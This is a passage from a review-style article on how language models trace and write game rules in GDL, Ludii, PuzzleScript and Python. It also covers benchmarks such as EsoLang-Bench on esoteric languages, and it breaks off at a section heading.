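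Models that reason before answering did much better. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were no longer affected by errors in the record. Without written reasoning, even very large models could do no more than six additions in a single response while staying right at least 80% of the time. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 73.4% after five GDL moves isn't directly comparable to its 120 additions, because each GDL move takes more than one step. The model has to derive every fact of the new position again, often through several layers of rules.

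Practice at applying rules seems to help as well. In *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025) wrote variants of solitaire in their own game description language and generated questions about how a game would proceed, with an explanation for each answer. Models performed poorly without further training. Training on some variants improved their answers on those variants and on others left out of the training. The models can't have memorised the rules of the variants left out, so they must have learned something more general about following rules. The result doesn't show whether the answers or the explanations in the training data were responsible for the improvement.

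### Later models

Świechowski and colleagues tested no models released after 2025. The closest evidence on later models comes from *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in September 2026, though its task does not use GDL. A model receives a grid of about 250 cells, the rules for one kind of operation (such as recolouring a connected region or sliding objects until they hit an obstacle), and a list of events. It must then give the complete final grid in one response, without tools. A simulator checks every cell.

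The strongest of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, copied the starting grid perfectly when there were no events, but its accuracy fell as the list of events grew. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to the model's score after one event.

| Events | Exact grids out of 192 | Observed | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 145 | 76% | 68% |
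| 16 | 87 | 45% | 46% |
| 32 | 57 | 30% | 22% |
| 64 | 25 | 13% | 5% |

The formula works well up to 16 events but predicts too few exact grids after that, probably because some operations are much easier than others. Of the 25 exact grids after 64 events, 24 came from two of the eight kinds of operation. Once the hard kinds have failed, the easy ones keep the average up, which may also be why Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline levelled off in the GDL games.

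Some failures were not tracing errors. The score of Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet fell from 71% after one event to 7% after 64, but 134 of its 192 answers after 64 events were invalid or empty. GPT-5.6 Sol returned a valid grid in all but one case after 64 events. After 16 events, most of its wrong grids differed from the right one in at most five cells, so an overlap score would have rated them highly.

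Grid-Bench also differs from GDL in that its cells keep their values unless an operation changes them, as variables do in Python. With 16 or more events, all six models were more accurate on cells that ended with their starting value than on those that didn't. Keeping old values is correct in Grid-Bench, but in GDL it produces the white squares in checkers. GPT-5.6 Sol's results therefore show that long sequences of rule applications were still difficult for a 2026 model, but not whether it would keep facts that GDL drops. Xu and colleagues also didn't ask the models to explain the rules, so their test measures only tracing.

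### Small error rates in long programs

The same arithmetic applies to writing GDL. Suppose a model uses the language's keywords correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a game needs 40 uses, the chance that the program contains no misuse is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The GDL description of chess in Świechowski and colleagues' collection has 102 rules just for determining the next position. At 98% per rule, the chance of getting them all right is 13%, and at 99.9% it is 90%.

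Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find the length at which success drops to a given level *s*:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that uses a construct correctly 98% of the time has about an even chance of getting 34 uses in a row right. At 99% reliability the number rises to about 69, and at 99.9% to about 693. An improvement of one or two percentage points would hardly show in a test of single uses, but it can determine whether a model can write a long game.

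A faulty program is weak evidence that a model can't use a construct it has explained, because a program can use the construct many times and a single mistake makes it faulty. If a model defined keywords correctly 98% of the time and also used them correctly 98% of the time, more than half of its programs with 40 keyword uses would still contain a mistake.

The share of programs that are faulty depends on how errors cluster as well as how many there are. If a model uses a construct correctly 98% of the time, a program with 40 uses contains 0.8 errors on average. That makes 80% of programs faulty if none has more than one error, but only 2% if every faulty program gets all 40 uses wrong. Misunderstanding a construct produces such clusters, because the writer makes the same mistake wherever the construct occurs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the smallest checkers game fit this pattern. It got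 every position right when the researchers supplied the current one, and nearly every position wrong when it began from `init`. Scattered errors would have produced scores between these two.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but a writer can fix whatever a GDL checker catches. The 45% is therefore an estimate of the share of first drafts without any misuse, and the share of games that play as intended after testing could be considerably higher. Checkers would help least with missing persistence rules.

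## Writing games in Ludii and PuzzleScript

When a model writes a whole game, the code may fail to compile, or it may compile but produce a different game from the one requested. Researchers have built systems that help the model with a grammar, tests, or a program that plays the finished game. The errors that remain after each kind of help give some indication of their cause. Most of these systems used models from 2024 and 2025.

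### Building a Ludii game from a small grammar

Ludii's grammar defines every valid form of a game description. One of its lines, slightly simplified, is `board ::= "(board" graph ")"`. This means that a board consists of the text `(board`, a graph and a closing bracket. Other lines define what can serve as a graph. The whole grammar is about 15,400 tokens, but a single short game needs only a small part of it. *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2024) therefore has the model write out the part it needs before it writes the game. The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that can take in only 8,192 tokens at once.

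The prompt contains the English rules of the game and three example games from the same category, each with its own small grammar. The model starts by writing a small grammar for the new game. A program deletes every line that doesn't occur in the real Ludii grammar, then looks for names that the remaining lines use but don't define. For example, if the line for `board` uses `graph` but no line defines `graph`, the program looks up `graph` in the full grammar and shows the model all the options, and the model keeps those the game needs. This repeats until every name has a definition or 20 rounds have passed.

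Next, the model writes the game. A parser, a program that matches text against a grammar, reads the code from the beginning, finds the longest part that fits the small grammar, and lists the symbols that could legally come next. In a Tower of Hanoi example, the valid part ends at `(board`, and the parser offers `rectangle` and `square`. The model picks one, the program adds it to the valid part, and the model rewrites the rest of the game from there. The process allows ten corrections and takes an average of 144 seconds per game, compared with 8 seconds for writing the game directly.

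The test set had 100 games of at most 300 tokens each. A game compiles if Ludii accepts it. A game that compiles is playable if nothing in its rules, such as a move that refers to a nonexistent position, prevents play. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning here means further training on Ludii games outside the test set.

| Help for the model | Compiles | Playable |
|---|---|---|
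| Three example games | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Examples, and the model writes a small grammar first | 48.3% | 43.3% |
| The same, with missing grammar lines filled in | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| The same, with the parser's corrections (full method) | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Examples and the exact grammar the game needs | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| The same, with the parser's corrections | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 59.7% | 58.0% |
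| Fine-tuning and the full method | 72.0% | 70.3% |

Writing a grammar first raised the share of games that compiled from 27% to 48%, so part of the problem was evidently that the model didn't have Ludii's legal forms at hand. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 46% of the model's games still failed to compile when the researchers supplied exactly the grammar lines that the correct game uses. The model didn't always follow a rule given in the prompt, and it may be no more likely to follow a correct definition from earlier in a conversation. Similarity to real Ludii code didn't ensure that a game compiled either. The games written from examples alone matched the wording of the reference games slightly better than those from the full method, but they compiled less than half as often.

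GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did hardly better than Llama when it had only the examples. Only 27.7% of its games compiled in Ludii, though all of those were playable. With the full method, 70.7% compiled but only 59.3% were playable, so about one game in nine was valid code but unplayable. Such errors can only show up once the code compiles. The method stopped helping with longer games. Among games of 500 to 1,000 tokens, 33% of Llama's compiled with the method and 36% without it, perhaps because the grammar lengthens an already long prompt.

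Some playable games still had the wrong rules. In a Latin square puzzle, where no number may repeat in a row or column, the model added an exception for 0 that the puzzle doesn't have. In a version of tic-tac-toe, it wrote the condition for a line of three without distinguishing between the players, so the rules didn't determine who had won. Both games were syntactically valid, so the parser reported no errors.

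Tanaka and Simo-Serra also measured each game's distance from the reference game, using features of the code and statistics from random play. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and every unplayable game scores 1. The full method lowered the average from 0.75 to 0.46, almost entirely because fewer games were unplayable. Unplayable games contribute 0.74 to the earlier average and 0.43 to the later one, while the playable games had an average distance of roughly 0.05 in both cases. By this measure, the grammar produced more playable games but did not bring them closer to the reference game.

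### Rewarding grammar and gameplay

A later method trains the model to write better Ludii instead of correcting its output. Tanaka and Simo-Serra (2025), in *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs*, began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an even smaller model, and fine-tuned it on 410 games. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four versions of each game, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score is the sum of two rewards:

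$$r=r_g+r_c,\qquad r_g=\frac{\text{length of the longest valid beginning}}{\text{length of the whole output}}$$

The gameplay reward, *r*<sub>c</sub>, is 0 if the game isn't playable. Otherwise, random players try out the new game and the reference game, and a program compares five statistics: how often a player has a choice of moves, how much of the board the pieces use, how many games run out of time, how evenly the players win, and how many games have a winner. (The last two apply only to games with at least two players.) If the new game has the value *ĉ*<sub>i</sub> for a statistic and the reference game has *c*<sub>i</sub>, then

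$$r_c=1-0.18\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i,\qquad p_i=1-\exp\!\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{\hat c_i-c_i}{0.3}\right)^2\right)$$

If the pieces should use the whole board but use only 70% of it in the new game, *p*<sub>i</sub> is 1 − *e*<sup>−1/2</sup>, or 0.39, and the model loses 0.07 from a maximum total of 2. A wrong rule lowers the model's total only if it makes the code invalid or unplayable, or changes one of these statistics.

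On 100 test games of up to 500 tokens, fine-tuning alone produced games that compiled 54.3% of the time and were playable 52.0% of the time. Adding the grammar reward raised these figures to 69.0% and 66.3%, and adding the gameplay reward as well raised them to 71.3% and 70.3%. The gameplay reward also reduced the average distance to the reference games from 0.37 to 0.33. The four extra playable games per hundred would produce about the same reduction on their own, so there is no clear sign that the games already playable became more faithful to the references. With the 2024 grammar method, 11.7% of this small model's games compiled, compared with 24.3% with examples alone. The researchers suspect that the method's many detailed instructions were too much for a model of this size.

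One test game was Tic-Tac-Mo, a three-player version of tic-tac-toe on a board of 3 by 5 squares. The model with fine-tuning alone wrote `(trigger "End" Mover Win)` among the rules for moving. Ludii's grammar allows only a `then` clause after `(trigger "End" Mover`, so the game didn't compile. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote the winning rule correctly, as `(end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))`, and the game ran. However, it gave the board as 1 by 5, although the prompt stated the size. Tanaka and Simo-Serra describe this output as close to the reference game. But when three players take turns on five squares, nobody places more than two pieces, so nobody can ever make a line of three. (Other runs sometimes produced the right board.)

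The model's version of the Knight's Tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square exactly once, also compiled and ran. However, it forced the knight to start in the centre, lacked the rule for winning, and got the knight's move wrong. Ludii describes such a move as a series of steps, where `F` means one square forward and `R` means a quarter turn to the right. A knight's move is `FFRF`, but the model wrote `FFR`, which goes two squares forward and then turns in place. A piece that moves only two squares in a straight line can reach about a quarter of the board, so it cannot complete the tour. Both sequences are grammatical, so a person would notice the error only by working out what they do or watching the piece move.

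Even the distance measure can miss errors like this. In the board game Yavalath, four in a row wins but three in a row loses. The fine-tuned model's version left out the losing rule, allowed an extra move within a turn and invented phases of play, yet its distance from the reference was only 0.012.

### ScriptDoctor

PuzzleScript poses a different problem because its games include levels as well as rules. In ScriptDoctor, a system by Earle and colleagues, the model receives documentation, games by human designers and some design ideas, and writes a complete game. If the game doesn't compile, the system sends the engine's error messages back to the model. If it does, a search program looks for the shortest solution to each level, giving up after a million positions, and the system tells the model whether the search found a solution and how long that solution was. The model has ten attempts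 to produce a game that compiles and in which every level has a solution of more than ten moves.

| Model | Compiles | At least one level solvable | All levels solvable in more than ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| o1 | 87% | 67% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 47% | 20% |

In a separate comparison with a longer prompt, 70% of GPT-4o's games compiled when the prompt included example games and 30% when it didn't. Without examples, most games failed to compile even after up to ten rounds of error messages. The messages can point to a faulty line, but they are a poor substitute for examples of the language in use. Earle and colleagues didn't run the system without feedback, so their results don't show how much the messages or the search program helped.

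The solve rates are a poor measure of how well the models used PuzzleScript's rules. A badly placed wall can make a level impossible even if every rule is right, and a faulty rule can make a level solvable, as in GPT-4o's game with the wall-destroying wizard. The search program's report that a solution exists doesn't show the model that the wizard shouldn't have that power. When the researchers asked for harder puzzles, the model often just added a few rows or scattered some obstacles. They suggest that feedback about individual rules, such as pictures of the moments when each rule applied, might help the model find faulty ones.

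### Writing the rules in Python

Models have seen far more Python than Ludii or PuzzleScript, so results in Python give some idea of which errors come from an unfamiliar language. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn English rules into Python functions that list the legal moves, update the position and recognise the end of a game. The model also received records of five games between random players. A program turned each recorded move into tests, such as whether the code produced the recorded next position. If a test failed, the model received the error and could revise the code, using up to 500 calls.

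For five games without hidden information, the final programs passed all their tests and were at least 99.9% accurate on 10,000 new moves. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four took two calls each, and backgammon about 17. A chess variant the researchers had invented took about five, so the model did not need to have seen a game's code before. The main failure was gin rummy, where the program still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls (the paper gives its pass rate as both 78% and 84%). The researchers attribute this to the game's multi-stage scoring procedure. A player that planned its moves with this program forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that used the true rules, by crashing or choosing an illegal move.

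A model that corrects a program after one or two failed tests was evidently able to write the right code, and its original mistake may have been a slip. But the failed tests also gave it the right answers for those cases, which it didn't have the first time. These results also don't show that Python caused the success, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, and the Ludii systems had no recorded games to test against.

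In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) tested models without giving them feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote 12 board games in Python. The researchers disguised the games, so that tic-tac-toe became "Peridot" and its pieces A and V, and played each one by hand. The models wrote each game freely, wrote it again with a supplied interface called Boardwalk, and also adapted their free versions to the interface. Boardwalk handles the display and the sequence of turns, and a programmer must write at least four functions, which check moves, detect the end of the game, name the winner and choose the next player.

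The interface reduces the amount of code but made the results worse. Of the 36 free programs, 19 had no errors, compared with 10 of the 36 written for the interface and 13 of the 36 adapted ones. Programs often crashed because the model left out `next_player`, one of the four required functions, although it had the documentation. Here too, a correct description in the prompt did not reliably lead to correct code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 20 correct programs out of 36 and none that were unplayable.

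Many of the other errors were in the games' logic. In games where players first place their pieces and later capture them, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o often wrote programs that ended after one move. The programs correctly included the rule that a player without pieces loses, but applied it before the opponent had placed any. In checkers, most programs did not enforce the rule that a player must capture when possible, although the prompt stated it. Becker and colleagues note that their own descriptions may have been unclear on such points.

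In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) scored the form of game code separately from whether it followed the game's rules. On seven games, GPT-4o's Python code passed 98.4% of the checks on form, such as whether it compiled and had all the required functions, but only 33.8% of the checks on rules. For gin rummy, it passed none of the rule checks. A language model wrote the scenarios for the rule checks, so some of the expected answers may be wrong.

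Four of these studies tested GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. The measures differ from row to row.

| Study of GPT-4o | Language and help | Valid code | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and Simo-Serra | Ludii, examples | 27.7% compile | 27.7% playable |
| Tanaka and Simo-Serra | Ludii, examples and grammar method | 70.7% compile | 59.3% playable |
| Earle and colleagues | PuzzleScript, examples and ten attempts | 67% compile | 40% have a solvable level |
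| Becker and colleagues | Python, no interface | 10 of 12 can be played | 5 of 12 have no errors |
| Becker and colleagues | Python, supplied interface | 8 of 12 can be played | 4 of 12 have no errors |
| Serapio and colleagues | Python, required functions | 98.4% of checks passed | 33.8% of rule checks passed |

The unfamiliar languages probably account for much of the invalid code, but GPT-4o also got many rules wrong in Python, even in programs that ran. A Ludii game with the wrong rules is weak evidence that the model misunderstands a Ludii construct, because the model may have trouble turning that game into a program in any language. The gap between valid and correct code is also common outside games. In *DSL-Bench*, seven open models wrote code in 18 domain-specific languages. On average, 31% of the code passed a syntax check and 12% did what the task required.

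### What execution feedback can repair

Serapio and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with rewards for passing their checks. The rewards alone raised its score for form from 77.5% to 83.3% but left its score for following the rules at about 8%. Fine-tuning on correct programs before the reinforcement learning brought the rule score to 14.4%. Running code thus gave the model a useful signal about the rules only after it had seen correct programs.

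For games with hidden cards, the code also had to include a function that reconstructs what might have happened so far. The trained model sometimes wrote a comment that this was too difficult and supplied a simplified function instead. Such a small model probably couldn't write the function at all. Still, the result resembles the gap between explaining a construct and using it correctly, because the model could describe a requirement that its code didn't meet.

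Tests also depend on which positions they cover. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a tiebreak based on the players' remaining pieces to a small board game. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of those between competent ones. Models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the game in Python from instructions that didn't mention the tiebreak. If a rule comes up in a random game with probability *q*, the chance that *N* random games never reveal its absence is

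$$P(\text{missed})=(1-q)^N$$

The chance that the tiebreak never comes up is 8% in 100 recorded games but 88% in five, the number Lehrach and colleagues used. A program without the tiebreak could therefore match every recorded move and still be a poor guide to play. Aguilar Martín gave a planning program a hand-made equivalent of a game without the tiebreak, and it won 40.4% of its matches against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even contest.

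The models did not add the tiebreak even when the examples included it. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate the rules they receive and don't infer missing ones from examples. This may be why feedback worked so well for Lehrach and colleagues. Their prompts contained the full English rules, so after a failed test the model could return to a sentence it had mistranslated. Games between skilled players make better tests than random games. In another game that Aguilar Martín designed, 2,000 random games failed to expose a faulty function, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent program exposed it.

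Random tests could miss the lack of a persistence rule in GDL in the same way if the fact it should preserve matters only in rare positions. If a test reaches such a position, the model may be able to add the rule, especially if the English description says that the fact should last.

### Explanation of the same constructs

None of these studies asked the models to explain the constructs they used. When the small Qwen model wrote `FFR` for a knight's move, it may not have known what `F` and `R` mean, or it may have misused constructs it could explain. The same uncertainty applies to the `trigger` clause in Tic-Tac-Mo and the missing `next_player` functions. Świechowski and colleagues tested how well models trace GDL rules, but not whether they can write them. No published study appears to have had a model explain the constructs of a game description language and then write code with them.

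The closest comparison comes from ordinary programming. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, GPT-4o earned the top grade on 69.8% of the OCaml programming problems and 58.4% of the conceptual questions. These scores suggest that it was better at writing code than at explaining it, but they don't show whether it can use the constructs it explains, because the two sets of questions don't match. The conceptual questions include proofs and questions about what a program evaluates to, while the programming problems range from simple recursion to type inference. A model could therefore fail a proof about one construct and correctly use another.

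## Languages with few programs to learn from

One proposed cause of the gap is that models see too little code in these languages. A model can learn what GDL's `next` means from a single sentence, which manuals, lectures and papers repeat in many forms. Only complete games show that a rule for what a move changes usually comes with persistence rules, which keep everything else the same. A model trained on thousands of GDL games could write persistence rules because they are a likely continuation, while a model trained on a few dozen would have to work out from the definition each time that the game needs them.

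If this explanation is right, the number of public programs in a language should affect how well a model writes code in it more than how well the model explains it, and working code should help a model more than a better manual. The PuzzleScript results fit this explanation, since GPT-4o's games compiled more than twice as often when the prompt included example games.

### EsoLang-Bench

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five obscure languages with very little public code. The models must solve 80 short problems in these languages, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and mark the start and end of a loop. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the interpreter can cross in four directions.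 Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda programs apply functions to one another without using variables, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

Each prompt contained 80 to 140 lines of documentation, including every instruction, some worked examples and a list of common mistakes. One of the researchers had used the same text and an interpreter to write solutions to most of the problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests for its problem.

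GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the best score by any of the five models ranged from 0% in Whitespace to 11.2% (9 problems) in Befunge-98, which GPT-5.4 achieved with up to five rounds of error messages and test results. Every problem solved in these languages came from the easiest quarter of the set.

Sharma and Chopra report that three more worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Their scores for each model and language give a smaller gain of about 0.25 points, or five extra solutions in 2,000 attempts. Examples had helped more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), where they raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. A few examples may be enough when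 a model can draw on a similar language that was common in its training data. If models write Brainfuck poorly because they were trained on few programs in it, we shouldn't expect three more to make them fluent.

### Invalid code and wrong code

When GPT-5.4 had only the documentation, its failures differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter rejected 15–20% of the failed programs as invalid, while 35–60% ran to the end and printed the wrong output. Typically the model chose a reasonable algorithm but was off by one memory cell, or sent the interpreter the wrong way at a branch in the grid. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its attempts failed before they ran. In Shakespeare, for example, characters spoke before the program introduced them.

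Sharma and Chopra suggest that this difference arises because models have seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to produce valid code, but not enough of the other three languages. However, their counts of GitHub repositories don't support this, because they found more for Whitespace (125) than for Befunge-98 (86). The split between the two kinds of failure also changed between versions of the benchmark. On the project page for the first version, EsoLang-Bench, 59.2% of the errors in Shakespeare occurred while the program was running.

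The models may have scored zero in Whitespace for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of the language's constructs. The interpreter rejected their answers because they contained visible text, such as an introduction in English. Yet Sharma and Chopra also describe Whitespace as a language that ignores all visible characters. A model that had learned this rule had some reason to think visible text was harmless, although the spaces in an English sentence would still count as code. The three worked examples for Whitespace were also benchmark problems. If the models had to solve those problems too, they could have scored 3 out of 80 by copying the examples, but none of them solved any, possibly because they were bad at reproducing invisible text.

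Sharma and Chopra conclude from the errors in Brainfuck that models "can learn syntax but not semantics". But they didn't ask the models what the eight commands mean. Documentation in the prompt supplies a definition, but doesn't show that the model could explain the construct or answer questions about it. A model might also be able to explain exactly what each command does and still lose count in a program with hundreds of them. The benchmark shows that documentation was not enough for models to program in these languages, but it doesn't test whether they can explain the languages better than they write them.

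### Scarce languages and hard languages

These languages are also designed to be hard to use. Brainfuck has no variables or named functions. A program that adds two numbers has to convert the typed digits into values and the result back into digits, one cell at a time. Models might do badly at this even if Brainfuck were as common as Python.

Sharma and Chopra answer this objection in an appendix. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't reduce models' accuracy to single digits, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made discoveries in mathematics. They add that models remain accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. But the models solved the 80 problems in Python, so the difficulty lies in expressing the solutions in Brainfuck, which an olympiad proof doesn't test. Rust is also a weak comparison, because it was not designed to be hard to write. Elsewhere in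 the paper, Sharma and Chopra call the exotic syntax a more important obstacle than the lack of training data. They also concede that showing scarcity to be the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as training models on varying amounts of an invented small language of matched complexity.

Better evidence comes from new languages that resemble familiar ones. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) used Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages whose first stable releases were in 2024. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 repositories for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit, compared with 22,200 for Racket and 21.5 million for Python. The study translated the same 227 hard problems into nine languages and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models without documentation.

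| Languages | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Python, Java | about 59–89% |
| Racket, Julia, Haskell, Lua, R | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 0–1% |

Gleam and MoonBit weren't designed to be difficult, so the models' near-total failure is hard to blame on the languages' design. However, models that had seen almost nothing about these languages probably couldn't have explained their constructs either, so data this scarce would leave no gap between explaining a construct and using it correctly.

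Giagnorio and colleagues then compared ways of teaching the models. They put worked examples in the prompt, retrieved relevant passages from the documentation, and trained models on the little code they could collect. Continuing a model's original training on this code, so that it learned to predict Gleam or MoonBit programs, worked best and brought accuracy close to 15%. This has to start from a base model, one that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, because further training of this kind can damage that ability. The researchers therefore added the ability afterwards, by arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

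$$W_{\text{final}}=W_{\text{base + new code}}+(W_{\text{instruct}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

The difference in brackets is the change that instruction training had made to an existing version of the same model. The combined model solved more than 25% of the problems. Real programs helped more than passages from the manual, as the scarcity explanation predicts. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers tested the documentation on instruction-following models and the continued training on base models, one of which was smaller.

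### The same languages with tools

The first version of EsoLang-Bench also tested coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. They were about twice as accurate as models given only prompts, and OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported far higher scores on the same 80 problems. The study left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter was slow. Each agent could run its code as often as it liked and submit three solutions per problem. The table compares some of the agents' results with GPT-5.4's best scores from prompts and feedback.

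| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, no tools | GPT-5.4, tools | Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools | Claude Haiku 4.5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70.0% | 7.5% |

GPT-5.4 thus went from an average of 5% to 99.7%, although the amount of public code had hardly changed. The scores also don't follow the number of repositories. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages, but it was the worst or tied for worst for all three agents. Scarcity may explain why models do worse in these languages than in Python, but the languages' design seems to matter more for the differences among the four.

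The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. To add two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. The Python program named the memory cells and tracked the pointer, so the agent no longer had to. To write such a generator, an agent has to know what each Brainfuck command does or find out by running it. GPT-5.4's earlier failures therefore probably came more from losing track of long programs than from misunderstanding the eight commands.

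When the researchers required the agents to write Brainfuck directly, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. This condition also removed the agents' access to the command line, so the ban on generators may not explain the whole drop.

Sharma and colleagues also compared giving agents a description of the successful method with giving them working code. Some agents received written advice based on Opus 4.6's work, such as generating the code from Python, keeping a map of the memory cells and testing each part. Others also received a small library of Python functions for generating Brainfuck, which contained no solutions to the problems.

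| Brainfuck problems solved out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The result shows how little a correct description can help a model that can't yet carry it out, although the description here was advice about a method, not a definition of a construct. The library also supplied part of the code, including functions for arithmetic and for printing numbers, so its benefit doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 learned to write better Brainfuck from examples.

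### Explaining and writing OCaml

Unlike these experiments, *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, by Zhang, Pientka and Si, scored explanations. It tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on OCaml, a language with much less public code than Python. The researchers gave each model 53 programming tasks from ten homework assignments, 150 faulty student programs to repair, and 50 conceptual questions. Each model answered everything five times.

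Four small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B) did three to four letter grades worse at writing code than at the other tasks. The gap was much narrower for the best models. This looks like what the scarcity explanation predicts, with small models able to discuss OCaml but not write it, though the share of answers that earned the top grade gives a different impression.

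| Model | Top grade, writing code | Top grade, conceptual questions | Code that could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 80.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 60.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 58.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 40.8% | 36.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 48.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9% | 34.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 16.8% | 67.9% |

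By this measure, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B were better at writing code than at answering conceptual questions, even though Gemini was one of the four models with the large gap in letter grades. Llama 3.1 8B was about equally bad at both. The letter grades differ so much because code that didn't compile received zero points, while a poor explanation still received about five on a scale that ends below nine. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported gap is also too large. Its conceptual answers received a B minus, but the study's own conversion table gives them about 5.2 points, on the border between C and D.

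The small models clearly lacked the ability to write valid OCaml. Llama 3.1 8B earned the top grade for about half of its code that compiled, although easy tasks are probably overrepresented there. It also repaired 42.4% of the students' syntax errors perfectly when given a single function and the compiler's message. So it could handle a fair amount of OCaml syntax, but not reliably across a whole assignment. A shortage of OCaml code in training or the model's small size could cause this, and the study didn't test the models on the same assignments in Python to separate the two. Patterns carried over from more common languages could also produce invalid code.

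The figures for GPT-4o don't show that it writes constructs it can't explain, because the two sets of questions cover different topics and test different skills. Working out what a program evaluates to, for example, tests tracing, so a model that gets it wrong might still define the constructs correctly. The models also wrote a whole assignment at once but answered the conceptual questions one at a time.

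Explanations and code were also marked differently. An explanation could lose the top grade for being too long, even if it was correct. When a question asked for a tail-recursive program, some models received the second-highest grade because they added an ordinary recursive version and a long account of why tail recursion matters. Code had to pass every test and use the techniques that the assignment required. A fair comparison would need matched questions about one construct.

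Tail recursion comes closest to a construct that models explain correctly but misuse in code. A function is tail-recursive if its call to itself is the last thing it does, which lets the program run without storing every earlier call. Zhang, Pientka and Si observed that the strongest models analysed tail-recursive functions well but had more trouble writing them. They give no separate scores for tail recursion, and describe some of the code's problems as stylistic.

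## Familiar meanings that override the stated ones

A second proposed cause, besides scarcity, is that a model has strong habits from other languages. A prior is a model's learned expectation of what a symbol means or what text comes next. After training on many programs in which `+` adds, a model has a strong prior that `8 + 2` is 10. If a prompt redefines `+` as subtraction, the model can repeat the new meaning from the prompt, but each time it calculates with `+`, the new meaning competes with the usual one.

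A model that habitually treats values as lasting until something changes them could leave out persistence rules when it writes a game in GDL and keep outdated facts when it traces one.

If a model lacks only practice, a familiar symbol with a new meaning should be no harder to use than a symbol it has never seen, because it has practiced neither meaning. If priors from the symbol's usual meaning interfere, the familiar symbol should be harder.

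### Altered rules and a check for understanding

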